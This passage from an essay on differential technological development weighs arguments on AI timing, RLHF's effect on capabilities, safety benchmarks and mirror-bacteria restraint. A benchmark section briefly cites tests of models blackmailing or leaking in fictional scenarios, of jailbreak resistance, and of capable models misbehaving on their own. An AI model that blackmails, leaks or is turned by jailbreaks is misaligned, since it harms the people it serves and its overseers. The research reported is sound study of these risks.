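Tomasik notices that Grand's defence resembles an argument that Bostrom found in the writings of Eric Drexler, an early theorist of molecular nanotechnology. The argument starts from the assumption that a technology is very dangerous and that people need a long time to prepare for it. They will begin to prepare only once they take the technology seriously, which will happen only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early will take longer to succeed because it has less existing technology to build on. So researchers should start immediately, to give everyone the most time to prepare.

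Suppose a research effort that starts in 2030 takes thirty years to produce a technology, and one that starts in 2040 takes twenty-five. The early start brings the technology in 2060 instead of 2065. If people begin to prepare only when the research begins, the early start gives them thirty years to prepare instead of twenty-five. But if they would begin in 2035 either way, it gives them twenty-five years instead of thirty. The argument for starting early therefore depends on the claim that only a large research effort will make people prepare, and that claim is its least supported step.

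Tomasik complains that this kind of reasoning can justify any position on how fast a technology should develop. Someone who wants to go slowly can say that the danger is a reason to take more time to reflect, while someone who wants to go fast can say that it is a reason to demonstrate the technology early, when it is still weak. Without evidence about how people would react, both can keep believing what they want to.

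Bostrom is sceptical for a different reason. He calls this "second-guessing", because it treats other people as irrational and tries to get a better response by playing on their biases rather than making an honest case. He compares it to the callous idea of welcoming small catastrophes because they might frighten people into preventing large ones. If everyone did this, it would be harder to know what people really thought or to trust what they said.

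The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has the same fear in *Superintelligence odds and ends III* (2014), although the argument would have suited him. He had worked on projects aimed at general AI while believing that slower progress was usually safer. He defended himself by saying that what matters is how fast people learn to control AI relative to how fast they learn to build it, and that his presence raised the share of AI researchers who cared about control. He admits that this defence could be wrong too, but readers can check it against what he and his colleagues go on to do.

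A narrower argument avoids the complaints of both Bostrom and Tomasik. Showing people a real danger in a weak system gives them evidence they can judge for themselves, so it isn't manipulation. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of his views, Ord expects gradual progress to make the United States and China more willing to agree not to build superintelligence. People now have to extrapolate to see the threat, but closer to superintelligence they could look at what existing systems do. In one sign of this, Clark's newsletter reports that after what he calls "warning shots", about 1,337 people at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

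This supports studying existing systems and publishing what goes wrong, but not building stronger ones sooner. A demonstration is worth its risks if the weak system has the same fault the strong one would have, any harm stays limited, and the work does little to bring the strong system closer. Drexler also recommended starting early, from a low base, which is no longer possible for AI because a large research effort is already under way.

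### How Bostrom changed his list

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued for having superintelligence early, so that it would come before nanotechnology. He reasoned that a superintelligence would speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive replicators and adequate defences against them, while having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human minds into computers, so it might be better to have it first if copying minds was the safer route to superintelligence. He also recommended pursuing information technology as vigorously as possible, though twelve years later he judged faster hardware undesirable.

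Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped people build replicators more than defences. But he has gradually come to think it plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop protective technologies, and he finds this unsettling.

A simple formula shows what has to change for early superintelligence to go from protective to dangerous. Let *h* be the yearly hazard from everything else, and let *s* be the chance that the arrival of superintelligence goes well if it happens after *T* years. Then

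chance of a good outcome = e^(−*hT*) × *s*

Waiting another year helps as long as *s* grows by a percentage greater than *h*. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) attributes this result to a 2021 model by Binder. In 2002 Bostrom treated the dangers of superintelligence as unavoidable. If that means *s* is the same whenever superintelligence arrives, waiting only adds risk from other sources. In 2014 he stressed that an earlier arrival leaves less time to learn how to control AI, which means that *s* rises with time. If *s* is 80 per cent and *h*, the total risk from other dangers, is 0.1 per cent a year, a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises *s* by more than 0.08 percentage points. If *h* is 2 per cent a year, the delay would have to raise *s* by about 1.6 points.

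His 2026 paper leans towards speed again, but for a different reason. Here he considers only the interests of people now alive, who will die of something else if AI doesn't kill them. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. If people have forty years left on average, and superintelligence could give them 1,400 by ending ageing, then launching it immediately raises their life expectancy whenever

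(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only twenty years, the limit would be about 33 per cent. When Bostrom lets people wait for AI to become safer, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. For many of his assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to general AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

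Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's calculations leave out future generations and digital minds that might deserve moral concern. In his forum post introducing the paper, he says he had planned to examine existential risk too but left it out because of length. That omission makes a large difference. People now alive have forty years left on average, a yearly hazard of about 2.5 per cent, so for them a delay is worthwhile only if it raises an 80 per cent chance of success by roughly two points a year. For humanity as a whole, with other dangers at 0.1 per cent a year, a twentieth of that improvement would be more than enough to justify waiting.

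## Why do judgements about whole categories mislead?

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik warns readers not to apply his ranking of fields to single projects. He compares his generalisations to the claim that girls are better at language than boys. That may be true on average, but abilities overlap so much that a child's sex is a poor guide to how well the child reads. Similarly, technology and social science each contain many very good and many very bad advances.

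A project's category can be a weak guide to its effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose technology projects have an average effect of −1 on the world and social-science projects an average of +1. Within each category, effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of projects fall within five points of the average. If one project is picked at random from each category, the technology project's effect minus the social-science project's averages −2, with a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. The technology project is better about 39 per cent of the time. About 42 per cent of technology projects do good, and the same share of social-science projects do harm.

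A funder who can tell good projects from bad ones does much better than one who chooses by category. The better of two random technology projects is worth about +1.8 on average, more than a random social-science project. If the standard deviation were 1 instead of 5, a random technology project would be worth more than a random social-science project only about 8 per cent of the time, and category would be a good guide. Category becomes less useful as the variation within categories grows relative to the gap between their averages.

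Nobody has measured either quantity. Tomasik expects the variation to be large, at least for economic growth. He thinks growth in the abstract has diffuse effects, but any actual scheme to promote it pushes in a specific direction, where the balance between technology and wisdom is more uneven.

### Lions and lambs

In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann argued that people can't sort technology into a harmful part and a useful part, writing that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". If people could judge the two parts separately, the overlap would be less of a problem. Von Neumann was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and one of his computers had helped to build the hydrogen bomb.

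One of his reasons was that the sciences are so intertwined that blocking one harmful branch forever would mean ending all technological progress. Another was that governments had worked hard to keep secret military science separate from open science, but had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. He expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten years.

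His most vivid example was control of the climate, which he thought would probably come within a few decades. Spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over an ice sheet would make it reflect less sunlight and melt. He guessed that this would cost about as much as building a railway system. But even the most constructive scheme would depend on knowledge that could also be used for "climatic warfare". Reactors also had both kinds of use. They promised cheap electricity, but until then most of the work on them had gone into making plutonium.

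Inseparability is a strong reason to distrust judgements about whole sciences, such as nuclear physics or biology, but a much weaker reason to distrust judgements about particular techniques. Nobody could have learned how to get electricity from fission without also learning things useful for bombs. But physicists could do as Bostrom would like and leave alone laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium, while carrying on with nearly everything else.

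Clancy adds that it may be enough to keep protective work ahead of dangerous work for a time. If AI could soon transform the world, a lead of several years could be quite valuable, and von Neumann seems to have thought a lead that long was feasible.

### Who holds it, and what comes next

Even a narrow technology may have no fixed effect on risk, because much depends on who has it. In 2002 Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, because it makes regulation easier to enforce. Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default, and notes that many people see it as a tool of tyranny. Bostrom also wrote that a development which helps attack and defence equally is still an advantage if "countries we identify as responsible" make it, but rival countries are unlikely to agree on which ones those are.

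Nielsen gives five more cases in which well-informed people disagree about whether a technology is protective. They are not equally hard.

A nuclear second-strike capability lets a country retaliate even after a nuclear attack. It threatens mass death, but its purpose may be to deter attacks. Nielsen thinks the balance between danger and deterrence may depend on the country's institutions, its doctrine on using force, its relations with other countries, and how easily it could use the same weapons to strike first. The ambiguity is serious because all of these can change while the missiles stay the same.

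Reagan's missile shield, which might have made an American first strike more likely, is at least as difficult. It also shows that a later invention can reverse the effect of an earlier one. A retaliatory force may keep the peace while both sides are vulnerable, but if its owner then builds a shield, the same missiles become much more useful for starting a war. AI may have a similar effect on virus research that is already published.

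Brain-computer interfaces are hard to judge as a category, mainly because they are at an early stage and most of the products have not been designed yet. They might help people keep up with superintelligent AI, or they might let companies, governments or hackers influence what people think. Nielsen expects the result to depend on choices that developers make, such as who owns the devices, how secure they are and whether open-source versions exist.

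Vaccines are only slightly ambiguous. A government could withhold a vaccine from people it wanted to harm, or vaccinate its own soldiers before releasing a disease. Invaders are said to have spread smallpox deliberately, relying on their own immunity. Nielsen still thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, and the exceptions he allows, such as a vaccine made for a biological weapons programme, are easy to describe in advance.

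According to Nielsen, Bostrom treats geoengineering as obviously offensive, but Bostrom's warning was about forms that would let random individuals drastically change the climate. Someone could share that worry and still support a method that only large governments could carry out, so part of the disagreement disappears once people say which method they mean. The remaining disagreement is serious. Alan Robock, an expert on particles in the stratosphere, has warned that geoengineering might disrupt the Indian monsoon and threaten the food supply of a considerable part of the world's population. A well-meant project could therefore help one region and badly harm another, as von Neumann had already recognised.

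Nielsen thinks some technologies clearly reduce risk, such as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft. But these are narrow categories of existing technology with well-understood uses, and differential technological development is supposed to guide decisions about new technologies over the long run.

### Does "AI safety research" make AI safer?

People who work on safety can still speed up the thing they are afraid of, even though the label "safety research" looks more reliable than most because it states the purpose of the work. Nielsen is one of many who argue that some safety research has plausibly brought superintelligence closer and may have done harm.

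The best-known dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. Christiano worked on the method from 2017 to 2020 as research on making AI do what people want. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch.

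Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his decision by arguing that the method did not yet matter much commercially, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He also thought it increasingly certain that others would have developed it anyway. More generally, he expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of progress in capabilities, since they are few and are not trying to speed it up.

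In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic said that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Another commenter thought the excitement about ChatGPT came mainly from its free and convenient chat window.

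The most direct evidence was a comparison of two earlier OpenAI models, one trained on answers that human reviewers rated highly and the other with full RLHF. A defender of the research had seen head-to-head tests that showed a real but modest difference. However, OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of full RLHF.

The critic put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion for 2023, so an extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5 per cent of that. The critic thought this money would be three to five times as effective at speeding up general AI as other AI spending. The defender estimated that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed general AI by only one to four weeks. The critic saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

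All these figures are guesses, and some come from people with a stake in the answer. The argument that others would have built RLHF anyway also helps Christiano less than it seems to, because it reduces the benefit of his work as well as the harm. If a commercial team would have done the same thing a year later, his work brought both better-behaved and more marketable models forward by only a year. The two effects are linked because a model that does what its users ask is both easier to control and easier to sell. If the delay of one to four weeks is about right, a modest contribution to safety would justify the work, but that leaves out any lasting damage from the race.

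In *Safetywashing*, their term for passing off improvements in capability as progress on safety, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much safety and capability overlap. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They combined each model's scores into a single total, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71 per cent. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by this total and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the more capable model always scores as safer, and −100 per cent means that it always scores as less safe.

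| What a high score on the benchmark means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY, used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 89% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Holding conversations of the kind people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Matching confidence to accuracy (calibration error) | 20% |
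| Resisting tricks written by humans to get harmful answers | −31% |
| Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general ability. Tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so by this measure the top four benchmarks are hardly distinct from capability tests. Even within a narrow topic, the result can depend on the measure used. Calibration's correlation with general ability rose from 20 to about 96 per cent when they measured it with the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy.

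These figures compare finished models, so they don't show what any research project caused. A high correlation means a score will probably improve as companies build more capable models, which is a good reason for safety researchers to work on something else. It doesn't mean that work on the problem speeds up capabilities. The figure for biological weapons is negative almost by definition, because the test rates a model as more dangerous the more it knows.

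Later work supports the distinction but makes the numbers look less stable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests had a correlation of +0.60 with success at practical tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and only +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). With about 40 models, the last two figures became −0.16 and +0.34, though the changes could be due to chance. Two safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, which suggested a strong trade-off, but +0.02 among eighteen. The weaker correlations in *Safetywashing* deserve the same caution because they come from only 26 models.

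Wang and colleagues also examined a benchmark in which models judge whether an AI agent's recorded behaviour is unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models on the main score.

Other reviews suggest that making models more capable is a poor substitute for work on safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary findings that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), training aimed at safety made AI agents much less vulnerable than general improvements alone would predict. Some safety research therefore reduces risk in ways that general progress does not, but the label "safety research" isn't enough to identify which projects do so.

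### Social science in the service of force

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, is as much social science as mathematics. Von Neumann helped found it and wrote its classic text with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. *Fortune* magazine, which published his essay on technology, introduced him as celebrated for his study of strategy in "poker, business, and war". The Institute for Advanced Study, where he worked, credits him with pioneering both game theory and nuclear deterrence.

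A theory of how opponents respond to threats helps a nuclear state get more of what it wants from the same number of warheads, and it has clearly made some very dangerous people more effective. It may also help two hostile states avoid a war that neither wants, so its overall effect is hard to judge.

Psychology offers a clearer case of harm. Research into "learned helplessness", the passivity that people and animals may show after suffering they cannot control, helped psychologists understand depression. After the September 2001 attacks, two psychologists drew on the same research to design the CIA's programme of brutal interrogation.

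### When the average is enough

Tomasik thinks judgements about categories are useful mainly for broad policy questions, such as whether to support more funding for engineering programmes in the United States. A legislature cannot examine every project it funds, and nobody knows what a first-year student will invent, so the category's average is the best guide available. The average is also more informative about many projects together than about a single one. With the invented numbers from earlier, moving one grant from technology to social science improves matters about 61 per cent of the time. Moving a hundred grants does so more than 99 per cent of the time, because the good and bad surprises mostly cancel out.

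Moving more grants does not correct a mistake about the averages themselves. If there is a one-in-six chance that technology projects are better on average, the chance of doing harm cannot fall below one in six, however many grants are moved. This limit matters because Tomasik's averages are guesses.

He is more confident about narrower choices. He thinks education as a whole has both good and bad effects, since it speeds up technology as well as wisdom. But he thinks shifting it towards philosophy and interdisciplinary work would be good for people with many different values. He doesn't want students to study only the humanities, because people who hope to steer technology have to understand it.

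General rules can also be useful even when someone could examine the individual project, because that person is often the one who wants to carry it out. People who enjoy building AI can usually find a reason to exempt their own project, and a rule such as "don't speed up AI capabilities" leaves less room for such exceptions.

Whether such a rule does better than individual judgement depends on how bad the category is. Suppose again that technology projects have an average effect of −1 point. Their backers estimate each project's effect with a standard error of 5 and go ahead whenever the estimate is positive. If the backers are unbiased, the projects they choose produce a gain of nearly 1 point per proposal. A ban on all technology projects would gain nothing, and would do better only if backers overrated their projects by more than 8 points on average.

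In a field where projects average −5, which might be true of research that makes viruses deadlier, the ban does slightly better even if the backers are unbiased. More than half of the projects that look good to them are harmful.

A rule also works only if people cannot easily relabel what they are doing. Ren and colleagues describe how work comes to count as AI safety because a well-known safety researcher did it, because a company wants to look responsible, or because the applicant hopes to please a funder. A funder that supports safety and avoids capabilities will therefore be offered a good deal of capabilities research described as safety. Rules about a specific activity are harder to get around with self-serving arguments than rules about its purpose, since a uranium enrichment plant, for example, is much harder to disguise.

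## How should a particular project be assessed?

Most projects break no such rule, and somebody still has to decide whether to support them. Suppose a team asks for a grant to build a program that finds security flaws in other people's software. The team could call this "computer security", which sounds protective, or "AI capabilities", which doesn't. A funder would learn more by asking:

1. What exactly will the money pay for, and what will happen to the result?
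2. How much sooner will the result arrive because of the grant?
3. What else will the work speed up?
4. Who gets the result first, and do attackers or defenders gain more?
5. How will rivals respond?
6. What will the work add to understanding or to institutions?
7. Can anyone undo it?
8. On which values does the verdict depend?

The list draws partly on earlier work. In early notes from 2015, also called *Differential technological development*, Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, compared the danger of bringing advanced AI forward with the benefit of spending less time exposed to other dangers. He added that it matters who gets the technology first. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk recommends analysing the specific activity and discusses rivals and people with conflicting values. The question of whether the result can be undone was central to a 2024 warning by 38 scientists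 about mirror-image bacteria. The list adds to these sources by treating the release plan as part of the action and counting institutions separately.

### What the grant changes

All the figures in this example are invented. The grant brings the flaw finder forward by three months. Each month that defenders have it saves them $40 million, because they can fix flaws before anyone exploits them. Attackers do $60 million of damage in each month they have it.

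If the team publishes the program as soon as it works, both sides get it three months early, and the result is 3 × 40 − 3 × 60 = −60, a loss of $60 million. If the team gives it only to defenders for two months and then publishes it, attackers get it just one month early, and the result is 3 × 40 − 1 × 60 = +60, a gain of $60 million. The code is the same in both cases, so a funder who approves "a flaw finder" without agreeing how the team will release it can't tell whether the project will do good or harm.

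The answer also depends on what would have happened without the grant. The table gives four possibilities, in millions of dollars.

| With the grant | Without the grant | Savings | Damage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets it now | Everyone gets it in three months | 120 | 180 | −60 |
| Defenders get it now, attackers in two months | Everyone gets it in three months | 120 | 60 | +60 |
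| Defenders get it now, attackers in two months | Defenders get it in three months, attackers in five | 120 | 180 | −60 |
| Everyone gets it now | Attackers get it in three months, defenders in five | 200 | 180 | +20 |

The grant therefore gets no credit for giving defenders a head start if another team would have given them the same head start later. Publishing immediately, which looked harmful, is slightly beneficial if criminals would otherwise have built the program first.

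The funder could estimate the three months by asking which other teams are working on the problem, when they expect to finish, and whether the applicants would find the money elsewhere. A grant for work that would have happened on the same date has no effect except to use up money the funder could have spent on something else.

More acceleration isn't always better, even for a useful project. With a two-month head start, each month of acceleration after the first two adds $40 million in savings but $60 million in damage, so a grant that brings the program forward by six months loses everything gained in the first two. The average acceleration is therefore misleading. An even chance of six months or nothing averages three months, but its expected value is zero, while a certain three months is worth $60 million.

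### The price of a day

Work on a flaw finder may also produce methods that make AI better at programming in general. If this work brings general AI forward by one day, the grant with the head start breaks even only if that day costs less than $60 million.

Beckstead's notes give a rough estimate of how much risk a delay in AI might add. He used a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk in Oxford. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe AI would make these other risks negligible. On these assumptions, getting AI a year sooner removes 14 ÷ 85, or about 0.16 percentage points, of other risk. Speeding up AI by a year is therefore safer on balance unless it raises the risk from AI by more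 than 0.16 points, or about 3.3 per cent of the original 5 points.

Whether faster AI lowers the total risk depends on how much people would learn in the lost year. In Beckstead's illustration, twenty more years of research would halve the risk from AI. Losing a year of research then adds 0.125 points of risk, slightly less than the 0.16 points that getting AI a year sooner removes. But if ten years of research were enough to halve the risk, losing a year would add 0.25 points, and faster AI would raise the total risk by about 0.085 points.

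For a single day, that increase is about 1 in 430,000. If we value each of the eight billion people now alive at a million dollars (another invented figure) and ignore future generations, the day costs about $19 billion. The $60 million gain from the flaw finder would cover less than five minutes at that rate. In Beckstead's own illustration, the day is instead worth about $9 billion in reduced risk. Either way, the side effect is far larger than the grant's intended effect, and whether it is good or bad depends on a guess about how fast safety research works.

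Beckstead had little confidence in the survey and suspected that it drew people who were unusually worried. If the risk from AI is ten times all the other risks together, speeding AI up by a year is harmful if it raises AI risk by more than 0.12 per cent. If the risk from AI is a tenth of the others, the threshold is nearly 12 per cent. He also pointed out that dangers don't arrive evenly over time. If AI is due in 2050 and a dangerous form of nanotechnology in 2060, bringing AI forward doesn't reduce the risk from nanotechnology, because AI would have come first anyway. The same research paper may also bring AI forward by more when AI is close than when it is a century away.

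In practice, the assessment should establish whether the flaw finder would advance general AI at all. It might have almost no effect if the team relies on an existing model and keeps any new training methods to itself. If the team instead trains a stronger programming model and publishes how it did so, the effect might be considerable, and in that case the savings on security are a minor part of the decision.

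### Attackers, defenders and rivals

The *offence-defence balance* is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, given who holds it and when. In the example, attackers gain more than defenders from each month with the program, but defenders still gain more overall if their head start is longer than one month. With a head start of exactly one month, the savings from three months of defensive use (3 × 40) equal the damage from two months of attacks (2 × 60).

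The head start also ends if the program leaks to attackers. The grant is worth making only if the chance of a leak on the first day is below 50 per cent. Keeping the program from attackers for all three months would be better still, at +120, but a secret gets harder to keep over time and as more organisations share it. Sharing the program with only a few large companies would make leaks less likely but would leave hospitals and small firms unprotected.

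The monthly figures would also change. Attackers can no longer use a flaw once defenders fix it, so a flaw finder might favour defenders in the long run even if it favours attackers at first. But a fix protects only the machines where people install it. Attackers can study a published fix to learn what was wrong, then look for machines that nobody has updated.

Rivals may react to the grant. If a hostile government hears about the project and speeds up its own, and attackers get such a program a month sooner, that does another $60 million of damage and cancels the gain. A competing company might drop its waiting period because it fears losing customers. Other reactions could help, such as software makers fixing old code because they know such programs are coming. The funder can test its guesses by looking at how the same rivals reacted to earlier projects. For AI, Beckstead adds that developers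 seem more likely to put safety first in a stable and peaceful world than in a tense one, so a project that alarms rivals may do harm even if it finishes first.

### What is left afterwards

The months before release could also leave defenders better organised. To give them a head start, the team has to work out whom to trust, how to send them the flaws safely and how much time they need. If software makers keep that arrangement, they may be able to use the next such program a month earlier, which would be worth another $40 million. This gain counts only if nobody would have set up the arrangement otherwise.

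An assessment should consider institutions separately because they don't speed up when technology does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares tenfold technological acceleration to a century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It gives the example of an American advisory committee that met to consider a covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Even an excellent flaw finder couldn't shorten a delay like that.

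The funder should also check which steps could be reversed. It can stop payments if it pays in instalments, and the team can switch off a service that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a program that strangers have already copied. That favours running the program as a service at first, since everyone will know much more after two months of use.

Finally, adding up dollars hides some value judgments. The "attackers" may include police who exploit a flaw to read a suspect's phone, and the "defenders" may include a government that wants to protect its own surveillance system. A dollar lost by a bank may matter less than a dollar lost by a hospital. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will put a much higher price on the day of general AI. People with conflicting values can still use the same estimates, as long as the funder says which values it used to calculate the total.

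### The scientists who argued against their own goal

Biologists have assessed mirror bacteria in this way, though nobody can make them yet. Many of the molecules of life could exist in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves, but all known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed.

The idea of making mirror bacteria attracted researchers for some years. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, describes a four-day meeting in Virginia in February 2019, where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were a favourite. They might reveal something about the origin of life and produce drugs that the immune system would leave alone. John Glass, a pioneer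 of synthetic cells who was there, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool, and that there was no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist in the room.

At about the same time, Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biological risks, including mirror life. In February 2022, Esvelt described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. In late 2023 and early 2024, a larger group asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared the first grant to explore the technology. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was unworried at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered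 the earlier steps by which the body detects an infection, many of which depend on the handedness of molecules.

The group published its warning in *Science* in December 2024, with a 299-page technical report. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) write that most of them began as sceptics. Their main concern is that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, though they admit that the analysis is uncertain. Jonathan Jones, a member of the group, told CNN that the chance of something bad happening is low but the consequences would be "really awful" (Hunt, 2024, *Scientists warn of ‘unprecedented’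 risks of research into mirror life*).

They weighed this against fairly small benefits. Mirror molecules may make good medicines, but chemists can produce them without mirror bacteria. The group then looked for ways to get the benefits safely and found none it trusted. Laboratories have accidents. Researchers could make the bacteria dependent on something not found in nature, but once such an organism existed, someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some people and some fields, but nobody could deploy them across all the world's ecosystems. This differs greatly from the case of the flaw finder, where a two-month head start was enough to change the verdict.

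Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even with safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted funders to refuse to support research aimed at creating them, and they wanted steps to prevent the production of a few key precursors. But they asked for no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, and thought that most research on synthetic cells should continue. They also suggested studying detection and defences, which requires no mirror bacteria.

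### What the critics dispute

Some critics doubt the danger of mirror bacteria. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, argues in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and wouldn't survive well. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports modelling that suggests natural cells would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. Others note that some carbohydrates on the surface of ordinary microbes already come in both mirror-image forms, and that the immune system recognises both. According to a summary from the US National Academies, significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking.

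Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, objects mainly to restricting research on mirror organisms so early. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) accepts that nobody should create dangerous organisms of either handedness, but he thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science. He compares early limits on research to banning alternating current long before anyone electrified cities. If a danger this distant justified a moratorium, he argues, many other fields would need one too. He would rather update the rules as knowledge grows, and he proposes the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts as a checkpoint. He thinks there would still be time to regulate after that.

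Even if the doubts about the danger are reasonable, creating a mirror bacterium may not be worth the risk. Suppose it would bring $10 billion of benefits that nothing else could, and that the worst outcome would kill a billion people, with each life valued at $1 million. (Again, the numbers are invented.) Creating it is a bad bet if the chance of that outcome is above 1 in 100,000. Ellington told Ornes that mirror life is about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, but he also said that so much is unknown that assessing the risk is very difficult. Someone who doubts the danger would need to be extremely confident to recommend going ahead, and modelling of how cells compete can hardly justify that much confidence.

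Zhu's objection is stronger where the benefits are larger, so the main dispute is about the mirror ribosome, a ribosome being the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala and others would stop short of making one, because they think it would then be fairly straightforward to create a living mirror organism. Zhu thinks a mirror ribosome would greatly speed up the search for new drugs and would still be far from a living cell. Both sides could agree about mirror organisms and still disagree about the ribosome, because they differ on how much easier it would make creating an organism.

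His checkpoint may also be closer than it seemed. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported building a synthetic cell from non-living components. The cell, called SpudCell, could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by an academic host of a recent meeting on the subject, stresses that SpudCell is neither mirror life nor properly alive. It also mentions a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a sufficiently powerful AI could considerably shorten the time needed to make a mirror bacterium. A plan that relies on having time after the checkpoint is less safe if AI shortens that time.

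### What has followed

After a February 2025 meeting at Asilomar, California, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. That year, two members of the original group wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. The Institut Pasteur held the first international conference on the subject in Paris in June 2025, and others followed in Manchester and Singapore.

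Funders and public bodies have responded differently to mirror biology research. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders told researchers that they would not pay for work aimed at mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026, the *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology*, by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, distinguished the low risks of mirror molecules from the "extraordinarily high" risks of self-replicating mirror life. In July the United States classed creating mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal money may not support.

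The Straits Times reports that, as of autumn 2026, there is no binding global ban, many restrictions don't apply to privately funded work, and scientists still don't agree on where the line should be.

Restraint is unlikely to come this easily elsewhere. Few researchers wanted to build mirror bacteria, success was at least a decade away, and hardly anyone stood to make money from it soon. A funder who refused to support the work could therefore expect it not to happen. Several of the people who warned against it were also giving up a goal of their own, which made them more credible than outsiders would have been.

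### Choosing a career

People can ask the same questions about their own work, but they have to allow for replaceability, meaning that somebody else may do the job if they don't. If a company hires the best applicant for a post in AI research, and the runner-up would have achieved 90 per cent as much, the person hired adds only a tenth of the job's output, plus any effect of the runner-up working elsewhere. As with Christiano's work on RLHF, replaceability weakens the case for taking a good job as much as the case against taking a harmful one. The argument is weak for someone with rare skills, or in a field so small that the vacancy would stay open.

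Tomasik's cousin is deciding between physics with philosophy and electrical engineering, a choice that is still far removed from any particular invention. If the engineering course is full every year, another student will take any place the cousin turns down, so the choice barely changes the number of engineers. How the cousin's work would differ from that student's matters more. A philosophically minded engineer who goes on to test safety equipment may do more good than a physicist who ends up designing faster chips. Once the cousin has an actual job in mind, the likely effects of that job should therefore outweigh Tomasik's slight preference for physics with philosophy.

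### When the estimates are too uncertain

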